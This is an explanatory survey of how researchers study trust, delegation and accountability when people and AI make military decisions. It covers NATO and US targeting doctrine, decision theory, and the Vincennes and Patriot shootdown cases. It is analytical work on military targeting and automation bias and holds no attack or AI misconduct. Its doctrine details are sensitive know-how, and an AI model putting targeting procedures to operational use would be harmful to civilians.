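# Frameworks for studying how people and AI make military decisions

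## Trust, delegation and accountability in military decisions

Military decision-making is how armed forces set objectives, assess their situation and decide when to use force. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has a part in most stages of this process. It sorts satellite images, proposes targets, drafts plans and steers weapons. Psychologists, organisation theorists, decision theorists, philosophers and lawyers all study how this affects human judgement, but they use the terms "trust", "delegation" and "accountability" in different senses. A psychologist who asks whether a radar operator trusted a display and a lawyer who asks whether the operator's commander took proper care may be studying the same incident, but they need different evidence and can both be right.

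### Where AI enters military work

Autonomous weapons, usually understood as weapons that select targets and apply force without further human intervention, draw most of the public attention. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed a 2023 call for bans and restrictions and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines that target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). Autonomy is a property of particular functions more than of whole weapons. For example, an air-defence battery may track and rank incoming objects by itself but need a person's approval to fire.

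Decision-support systems are probably the more widespread use. These systems are software that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations to accept or reject. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says such systems combine satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals, and that their main selling point is speed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that generates target recommendations or ranks options for a commander. The directive would therefore govern a weapon that chooses among a hundred buildings, but not a program that ranks those buildings for human approval.

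Planning and strategic advice form a looser group. Gallitelli (2025) examines AI in the staff procedure officers use to turn a mission into a plan, and argues that faster analysis does not remove the uncertainty of war. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a related distinction between forecasting where a shell will land, which physical laws support, and forecasting what the enemy will do next, for which nobody has an accurate model or much direct data. The report adds that large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it.

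AI also has more routine military uses, including logistics, maintenance, recruitment and health monitoring (Schraagen, 2024, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*). Schraagen expects armed forces to add AI to existing systems more often than they field a separate "AI system". This makes research harder because there is often no single AI decision to isolate.

### The targeting cycle

Most military uses of force planned in advance go through a targeting cycle of setting objectives, finding and checking targets, choosing weapons, authorising the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2021), and its US counterpart, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), both divide the cycle into six phases.

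In the first phase, the joint force commander sets objectives and guidance. NATO commanders work within limits that governments set, because the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad categories of things that forces may target. The commander can also delegate at this point by naming who else may approve targets.

In the second phase, staff develop the warehouse from a suspected target into a validated one. Intelligence staff build a file on its identity, location and function. US commanders may then ask intelligence agencies to vet the file by checking whether the building is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because it strains the agencies' capacity. Software that nominates targets faster adds to this load. Next, during validation, staff check whether striking the warehouse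 would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may fire). In NATO, a board that includes operations staff, intelligence staff and a legal adviser does this under the commander or a delegate. A validated target goes on a target list. Hospitals, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The ICRC notes that computers already do part of this work in some armed forces, and commanders treat the result as one source among several. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which NATO defines as a formal order to the air, land and maritime headquarters to engage them. Units plan and carry out the strike in the fifth phase, and analysts assess its effect in the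 sixth.

Someone must still approve the particular attack. NATO calls this power target engagement authority, and a commander who holds it may delegate it where the operation plan permits. The time available to decide varies greatly. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff did not expect or did not select in time, usually within the current 24 hours, and applies the same checks in less time. The doctrine does not cover close combat or limit self-defence, so a crew that fires at an aircraft it believes to be attacking does not go through the six phases.

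Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply throughout the cycle. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, for as long as they do so. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the actual death toll does not by itself show whether an attack was proportionate. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

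NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement in an armed conflict, so the warehouse needs one even if it has been called a "target", whatever list it is on. The ICRC insists that people must make this assessment, because the law places duties on the people who use a system, not on the system itself.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or another person under uncertainty. This definition draws on two much-cited works that differ slightly. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person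 reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and willingness as an intention that follows from it. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Wisniewski and colleagues use the example of a car's navigation system to reconcile this definition with that of Mayer and colleagues. The driver's attitude is that the system will probably get the car there on time, and the driver's intention is a willingness to follow the suggested route. In military cases, the step from intention to behaviour matters more than the step from attitude to intention. Mayer and colleagues also limit their definition to a trustee who seems to act with volition. Software fits that condition poorly, except perhaps for a user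 who treats it as a colleague, so findings about trust between soldiers do not automatically apply to machines.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's recommendations. Lee and See give several reasons why it may not match trust. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Mayer and colleagues explain that people cooperate even with those they distrust when a superior would punish a betrayal or when they have no alternative. Both conditions are common in armed forces, and a soldier ordered to use a system may rely on it without trusting it.

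In an invented example, Ana and Ben each use an aid that labels radar contacts as friendly or hostile, and both rate their trust in it at 4 out of 7 on a questionnaire. Ana has a minute for each contact and a second sensor to check against, and she accepts 60 of the aid's 100 labels. Ben has five seconds and no second sensor, and he accepts 95 of 100. A researcher with only the questionnaires would miss the difference in how much they rely on the aid, and a researcher with only the logs might wrongly conclude that Ben trusts it more.

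*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of human-machine teams in the US military, finds that researchers assess trust using surveys, behavioural measures such as willingness to take advice, and physiological signals such as brain activity. When researchers use behavioural measures, they record reliance and infer trust from it, but that inference fails in Ben's case.

Calibration describes whether a person's dependence on a system is deserved. Lee and See compare trust with the system's capabilities. Behaviour is easier to count in experiments, so there calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is for that task. Matching the overall rates is not enough. Suppose an aid labels about 80 of 100 contacts correctly, and an operator accepts 80 labels at random. She will accept about 64 correct labels and 16 wrong ones, and reject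 about 16 correct labels and 4 wrong ones. If the only labels are "hostile" and "friendly", so that rejecting one means choosing the other, she will be right about 68 times. She would have been right about 80 times if she had accepted every label. She would do better by relying on the aid in the cases where it works, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system or, in its temporal form, to a particular moment.

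Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. A person may act on wrong advice, or miss something because the system did not flag it. Lee and See describe an example of the second form, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Following wrong advice does not prove bias, though, because a person with no contradicting information may have had no better option. The ICRC's definition reflects this by describing people who favour the machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. The ICRC adds that stress makes the tendency stronger.

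Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. Lee and See use the broader term "disuse" for failures that occur when people reject what automation can do, and mention paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. To show algorithm aversion, a researcher must also know how well the person performs alone, because an officer who is right nine times in ten has good reason to overrule an aid that is right eight times in ten.

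### Delegation and the loop

Delegation means giving another person, unit or system the authority to decide or act within limits. Armed forces delegated authority long before they had computers. When a general lets a squadron commander approve strikes expected to cause less than a certain level of civilian harm, the order specifies who receives the authority, what it covers and its limits, and the general can withdraw the authority.

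Delegation to software is harder to find in orders and regulations. A decision-support system usually has no formal authority, because a person signs off on every recommendation. But if that person has twenty seconds and no independent information, the software has in effect made the decision. The ICRC calls someone in that position a "human rubber stamp". Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected decision support because they presume that it leaves the human part of the decision intact. Any account of delegation in these systems therefore has to cover both the authority that orders and regulations grant and the authority that people exercise in practice. Studying the second requires evidence about how much time and information people have and how often they reject a recommendation.

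Three common phrases sort systems by where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how controls are arranged, but they don't indicate whether the person understands the situation, has time to think or feels free to refuse. A supervisor with a stop button and two minutes to use it may have more influence over an outcome than an approver with a queue of eighty targets. Which phrase applies also depends on the decision, since a commander can be in the loop when a weapon is launched and out of it when the weapon picks its target an hour later.

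### Responsibility and accountability

Suppose now that the warehouse held grain, and that the strike killed a night watchman. "Who was responsible?" could mean four different things.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to a death, which may include image-recognition software that labelled crates as missile containers, an analyst who accepted the label, and a pilot who released the bomb. Role responsibility concerns the duties of a post. If the analyst's job included checking the label against a second source, the analyst had that duty whether or not the check would have changed anything. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and philosophers usually require that the person could have known what was likely to happen and had some control over it. Legal responsibility is what a body of law attaches to the conduct, such as criminal guilt for an individual or a duty of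 reparation for a state.

Whoever or whatever causes a harm may not deserve blame or be able to answer for it. Software can cause a death, but it holds no post and cannot be tried in court. A pilot can physically cause a death and may still deserve no blame. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame because nobody foresaw or controlled a machine's behaviour. Demands for meaningful human control are partly an attempt to prevent such gaps. They require people to stay involved in a use of force closely enough to shape it and answer for it.

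Many researchers now use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the warehouse strike, the actor might be the officer who approved the attack and the forum a court martial. The actor could also be a defence minister and the forum a parliament, which would change the explanation, the standard of judgement and the possible penalties.

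Bovens's test is useful because it turns a vague complaint about accountability into something a researcher can check. The researcher can ask whether any forum had the power to demand an explanation, whether surviving records would let it test that explanation, and whether it could impose consequences. An inquiry that publishes a full account but cannot impose consequences provides transparency without meeting the test for accountability. The test also separates accountability from blame, since an officer may have to answer for a strike and then be cleared. Accountability for software-assisted decisions probably depends heavily on record-keeping, such as whether anyone saved what the screen showed at the moment of approval.

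### What a framework does

A framework is a set of concepts and assumed relations between them that a researcher can use to decide what to observe, what to expect and what would be evidence against that expectation. A list of important topics is not a framework, because no observation could contradict it.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, offer a compact example. They treat a planner and an AI agent as a single team and describe it with six quantities that change over time. One of these is U, the authority that the team delegates to the AI agent. Its rate of change is

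dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is calibrated trust, S is the degree to which human and machine share a picture of the situation, σ is the uncertainty of the environment, and the three constants set how strongly each one counts. Authority should grow with trust and shared understanding and shrink when conditions become volatile. The test scenario is an invented proportionality assessment, for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. It starts with T at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, and with constants of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The terms come to 0.18, 0.0875 and 0.0875, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18. With uncertainty held at that level, authority can fall only after the first two terms together drop below about a third of their starting value. In the simulation trust does collapse, faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the machine's autonomy, and authority drops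 abruptly.

Observation could contradict this expectation. If teams in exercises kept handing over authority after their trust had collapsed, perhaps because orders required it, the equation would be wrong or would need another term. So far, the modellers have supplied the numbers and no soldiers have taken part. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether military teams behave that way.

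Frameworks differ in their unit of analysis. Lee and See study a person facing a machine, Maathuis and Cools study a team, and other researchers study an organisation or a state. Some study a sociotechnical system, meaning people, software, data, rules and organisation together. Mayer and colleagues warn that researchers studying trust make mistakes when they switch between levels without noticing. For example, "the army trusts the system" might mean that soldiers like it, that a procurement office certified it or that doctrine requires it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

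The frameworks also differ in purpose. Some describe how a decision came about, some predict what people will do, and some judge whether conduct was lawful or right. Each kind fails differently. A prediction fails when people do something else, but a soldier who breaks a legal rule does not make the rule false. A framework for judging conduct fails if, for instance, it cannot be used to reach a verdict from facts that anyone could have known, or if it leads to opposite verdicts on cases with no relevant differences.

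The third difference is data, which often determine what a researcher can do. Predicting reliance requires many repeated decisions with known right answers, which researchers can produce in laboratories but mostly cannot get from wars. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments on human-AI teams and finds that researchers studied performance most often and trust next. It calls for longer studies in real working conditions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier review of 76 studies, which found mostly laboratory work with limited application outside the laboratory. Judging a particular strike instead requires detailed evidence about a single event, including orders, logs and testimony that armed forces often keep secret.

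Four questions put such unlike frameworks on a common footing when each one meets a concrete case.

1. What is trust here? It may be an attitude on a questionnaire, an inference from behaviour, or something the framework leaves out.
2. What was delegated, and to whom? The answer has to cover practice as well as the written rules.
3. Who answers for the outcome, to which forum, and with what possible consequences?
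4. What evidence would show the framework wrong? If every outcome would have fitted equally well, the framework has explained nothing about the case.

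## The USS Vincennes, 1988: how a crew under pressure reads its instruments

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connected a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, recorded the radar measurements on tape second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared those tapes with radio recordings and testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Few wartime decisions allow such a direct comparison between instrument readings and people's beliefs about them.

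### Seven minutes

American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 Iraq had hit one of the warships, USS *Stark*, by mistake, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and at 10:13 Iranian time the cruiser opened fire on the boats.

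Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as local orders required for every aircraft coming from Iran. The airliner's transponder, a device that answers radar interrogations with a code, was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but it listed the flight's departure as 9:50. Radio warnings began at 10:19.

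At 10:20 the same supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis had recorded only Mode III from this aircraft. According to Fogarty, the supervisor was using a separate interrogation unit whose listening zone he had to move by hand. He had selected the airliner over the runway and left the zone there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. A crew member then tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain and his advisers. In the same minute one of the ship's guns jammed. To aim the other gun, the ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots, and books and equipment fell off the desks.

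At 10:21 the crew of the *Vincennes* told the task force commander that they would shoot the fighter at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn it first. An officer who had watched the altitude rise jumped up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors also thought the contact was an airliner. They testified that they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told.

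The aircraft reached 20 miles at 10:22, climbing through 10,000 feet. Rogers held his fire because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Until about 10:23:45, he received correct ranges and altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked contacts, began to report that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on as fact. Both men sat at consoles that showed a steady climb, while Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own display. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat. The first missile struck at 10:24:43, eight miles from the ship. The airliner was at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway and still climbing.

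### The expected cost of firing

A decision theorist would first ask what each possible mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, C_F the cost of firing on a civilian and C_M the cost of sparing an attacker, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake only if the aircraft is civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. Holding fire is a mistake only if the aircraft is hostile, so its expected cost is pC_M. Firing is cheaper when pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, and rearranging gives the rule

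p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If destroying an airliner and sparing an attacker are equally bad mistakes, the captain should fire when the probability that the aircraft is an attacker is above 50%. The threshold drops to 25% if sparing an attacker is three times as bad, and rises to 75% if destroying an airliner is three times as bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell two things apart, involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

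Bayes's rule describes how p, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, should change as evidence arrives. The captain multiplies his prior odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the report is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is civilian. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9 and a report of "F-14" is five times likelier if the aircraft is hostile. The odds become 5 to 9, or 36%, and he should hold fire if shooting down a civilian aircraft is as bad as failing to shoot down a hostile one. Now he hears the same report from a second person and treats it as independent evidence. He multiplies by five again and gets odds of 25 to 9, or 74%, so he fires.

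If the second person was only repeating the first, the second report adds no evidence and the probability is still 36%. The second report would raise his estimate above 50% only if its likelihood ratio, given the first report, were above 1.8.

Something like this double counting probably happened on the *Vincennes*. The F-14 identification rested on one momentary reading, which then reached people over the internal voice circuit, on the large display and in radio reports to other ships. Several crew members thought the ship's signals-intelligence room had also reported an F-14. The man on duty there denied it, though Fogarty thought the first alert probably came from that room. Three others supported the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that they may not have reached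 that view independently.

The aircraft's silence, to which Rogers gave weight, was also weaker evidence than it looked. The task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one either, because he was busy with the climb and two control centres. Silence was therefore about as likely from this airliner as from an attacker, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

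The starting odds are harder to settle. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, and Iran had flown one F-14 patrol from there on each of the previous eight days, which makes 1 to 9 look reasonable. Rogers could argue that an ordinary day's traffic is a poor guide during a gun battle, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April. But even a real F-14 might only have been on patrol. Someone has to make these judgements before the theory can be used to combine them.

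The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Rogers waited when the aircraft was 20 miles away, when doing so carried little risk. Waiting became riskier as the aircraft closed at about six miles a minute, because Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles and the ship's own defences became less effective inside ten. Even so, a ten-second delay would have brought the aircraft only about one mile closer, and the adviser could have read the altitude off his console in less time than that.

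Expected-cost theory works better as a standard for decisions than as a description of how people make them. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people images that a simulated AI had labelled and asked how likely they would be to delegate such decisions to it. Those who first had to agree or disagree with each label were more willing to delegate than those who did not. If the second group silently made the same judgements, the law of total probability implies that both groups should delegate equally often. For most of the time limits tested, they did not. The simplest explanation is that stating a judgement changes the judgements that follow. The participants were not in danger, but a sailor who has just announced that an aircraft is an F-14 may likewise have stopped weighing evidence as Bayes's rule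 assumes.

### Situation awareness and recognition

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. On the *Vincennes*, the trouble began with perception, when the supervisor attached another aircraft's signal to the airliner. That error led the crew to understand the airliner as an F-14 and project that it would attack. In the last minute, projection seems to have affected perception, as the expectation of an attack changed what the coordinator thought he saw.

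Rogers learned most of what he knew about the situation from others. He used "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless the captain overrules them, and he had the highest confidence in his adviser, who had served on the ship for five years. The adviser in turn trusted the operators, and told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Trust in this case was mainly between shipmates, so a questionnaire about trust in Aegis would have missed it.

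Endsley's usual way of measuring awareness is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask people what is going on. Nobody can do that in a battle, and memory is a poor substitute. Several of the crew recalled the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of firing or impact, when Aegis showed it above 12,000. It passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea, and Fogarty concluded that at least one of them was remembering the fall. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects more fundamentally that "loss of situation awareness" easily becomes another name for the error, because the investigator knows the right answer and faults the crew for not knowing it.

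Gary Klein, a psychologist, developed the recognition-primed decision model from interviews with fire commanders, who told him that they rarely compared options. An experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and uses that to judge which cues to watch, what should happen next and what usually works. The commander then imagines the usual response playing out, and acts if they foresee no problems. Klein's work helped start the field of naturalistic decision-making, which studies how experienced people decide in real settings.

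The model fits Rogers fairly well. Boats were attacking while a supposed fighter took off from Bandar Abbas, which matched what had happened in April. When the aircraft didn't emit the radar signals he expected from a fighter, he held off and waited for more information, as the model predicts. He then heard that it was diving, which fitted the pattern.

Recognition depends on experience, and the *Vincennes* had never been in combat. In an exercise near the Philippines that May, the crew had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic, but they told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted signal that friendly military aircraft send. Mode IV can't distinguish an airliner from an enemy fighter, because neither sends it. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners.

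The model is hard to test on a single event. Rogers gave the investigators sixteen reasons for firing, which sounds more like weighing evidence than recognising a pattern. But nobody can now tell whether he considered them at the time or assembled them afterwards. A fair test would have to start with a prediction that officers with different experience will see different things in the same display.

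### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony and the tapes disagreed. His report draws on their idea of "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Once the coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14, he expected it to dive and reported a dive. This differs from automation bias because the story came from intelligence warnings, recent events and a colleague's report, not from a machine's recommendation.

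The report also contains a more ordinary explanation. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his console. Either mistake would produce reports of a falling number without any psychological distortion. There is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations, though the first mistake fits poorly with the coordinator's testimony that he had reported a declining altitude.

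Sailors on the *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, saw it climbing and thought it was an airliner, and their captain judged it no threat. They had not been told to expect less trouble from Iran that weekend than the *Vincennes* crew had. But they were not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading for them, so comparing the two ships cannot separate the effect of expectation from the effects of stress and danger.

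The importance of the altitude error is disputed. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, but General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal".

### What TADMUS changed

Fogarty recommended research on stress in ships with complex command systems, and in 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. Psychologists and engineers put naval officers through simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous contacts and tested new displays and training.

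One prototype display plotted each contact's altitude and range over time, so an officer could see a climb without comparing numbers from memory. It also listed the evidence for and against the current identification and the assumptions needed to maintain it. This directly addressed scenario fulfilment, because an officer who believed the contact was an F-14 would have had the contrary evidence on the same screen.

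The training side of TADMUS drew on the finding that good teams pass on information before anyone asks for it, use standard phrases and correct each other's mistakes. Operators on the *Vincennes* knew the standard procedures for the voice circuit but did not always use them, and the circuit was so busy that people struggled to find a chance to speak. Its researchers developed a method, later called Team Dimensional Training, in which crews review their own teamwork after each exercise. The fleet seems to have adopted the training more fully than the prototype displays. Both were limited because officers in a simulator know that nobody will die.

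### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

In *What is Human in Judgment*, a paper mainly about an experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the *Vincennes* as their example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, in which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat Aegis as a case of bias against automation and towards the human.

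The inquiry does not support the first half of that claim. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". Aegis recorded a position, a speed, a rising altitude and a Mode III code. A careful reader could have inferred from these that the aircraft was an airliner, but not with certainty, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. People had entered the only two identities in the system, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14".

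The second half, algorithm aversion, comes closer to fitting the case. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, and the adviser's remark about reacting to people shows that he preferred human reports to displayed data. But algorithm aversion means rejecting advice, and the adviser did not look at the altitude at all. The difference affects the remedy, because the Navy would address aversion by trying to raise its crews' confidence in Aegis, but would address an unread display by moving the altitude to where the captain was already looking.

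The tapes also contradict the opposite account, published by the Stanley Center, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much. That account is partly right, since the supervisor did believe an instrument reading that belonged to another aircraft, and others may have thought the computer had worked out the resulting tag. The crew relied somewhat too much on an instrument and neglected a good deal of data, so the case is a poor textbook example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

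### Orders, design and the inquiry itself

The ship's orders, which every framework so far takes as given, had already settled much of the decision. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a captain declared an aircraft hostile, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent, and supplementary guidance stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." In terms of the threshold rule, the Navy had told its captains to weight C_M heavily. The order to label every aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy" also raised the starting odds that an aircraft was hostile, and Crist had that order corrected afterwards.

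Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have done the same thing. If he is right, the orders explain more of the outcome, and the misread instruments less, than psychologists tend to assume.

The crew's organisation also mattered. Rogers formally delegated nothing to Aegis, since he and his tactical action officer kept the authority to fire, but in practice he delegated the judgement of what the aircraft was. He had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and made him responsible for radio reports to the task force as well. A less experienced officer took over the old post, which Crist thought removed a double check on reports from the consoles. The tapes show that the new officer pressed the wrong buttons several times in the last two minutes, while another operator asked more than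 twenty times for authorisation that had not come through.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks further back, to the purchase and design of military software, whereas broader theories of accidents mostly cover how organisations run a system once they have it. It argues that armed forces usually hear from operators only at the end of development, when basic changes cost too much, and it includes the *Vincennes* among its four cases. The ship's large displays could not show live altitude, and the interrogation zone did not follow the aircraft that an operator had selected, which both fit the argument well. Crowe was right that Aegis performed as designed, but the design made both mistakes easy. A study of the crew alone cannot show that earlier consultation would have prevented them. That would require evidence from the 1970s and 1980s about what operators were asked and what they answered.

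The psychological frameworks do not cover who should answer for the deaths. President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened, before any investigation had begun (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty worked for Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the task force, so he was judging people in his own chain of command. He found no negligent or culpable conduct, and put part of the responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. He also recorded that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, but found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly.

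Crist did censure one officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that a commander was criticized for failing to verify what he told the captain. Crowe objected that a letter of censure is supposed to be private and instructive, which the publicity had made impossible. Covering memoranda released by the Department of Defense show that the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. Investigators could demand explanations and test them against unusually good records, but nobody on the ship faced a formal penalty. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on the shooting. Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

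## The Patriot shootdowns, 2003: automation inside an organisation

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 with Patriot missiles, killing three aircrew. They acted on wrong data, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had neglected mostly correct data fifteen years earlier. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where a small crew sits at consoles. Its software classifies whatever the radar tracks and can also run the engagement. Researchers traced both Patriot shootdowns beyond the crews to the Army's training, doctrine and earlier success with the system, so theories about organisations apply here as well as theories about operators.

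### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

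The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises how a Royal Air Force board of inquiry explained the mistake. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer IFF. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to match a Tornado starting its descent. The board wanted much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

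The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Its crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF but didn't know they needed it. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The board suspected that the missing equipment had kept the codes from arriving, although they would have helped only if the Tornado's Mode I was still working.

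Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. The board's findings are evidence against this, because a working Mode IV reply would have prevented the classification. Waiting would probably also have prevented the shootdown, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

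### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defence, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders changed their procedure after the Tornado shootdown. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone readied them. When a ballistic missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

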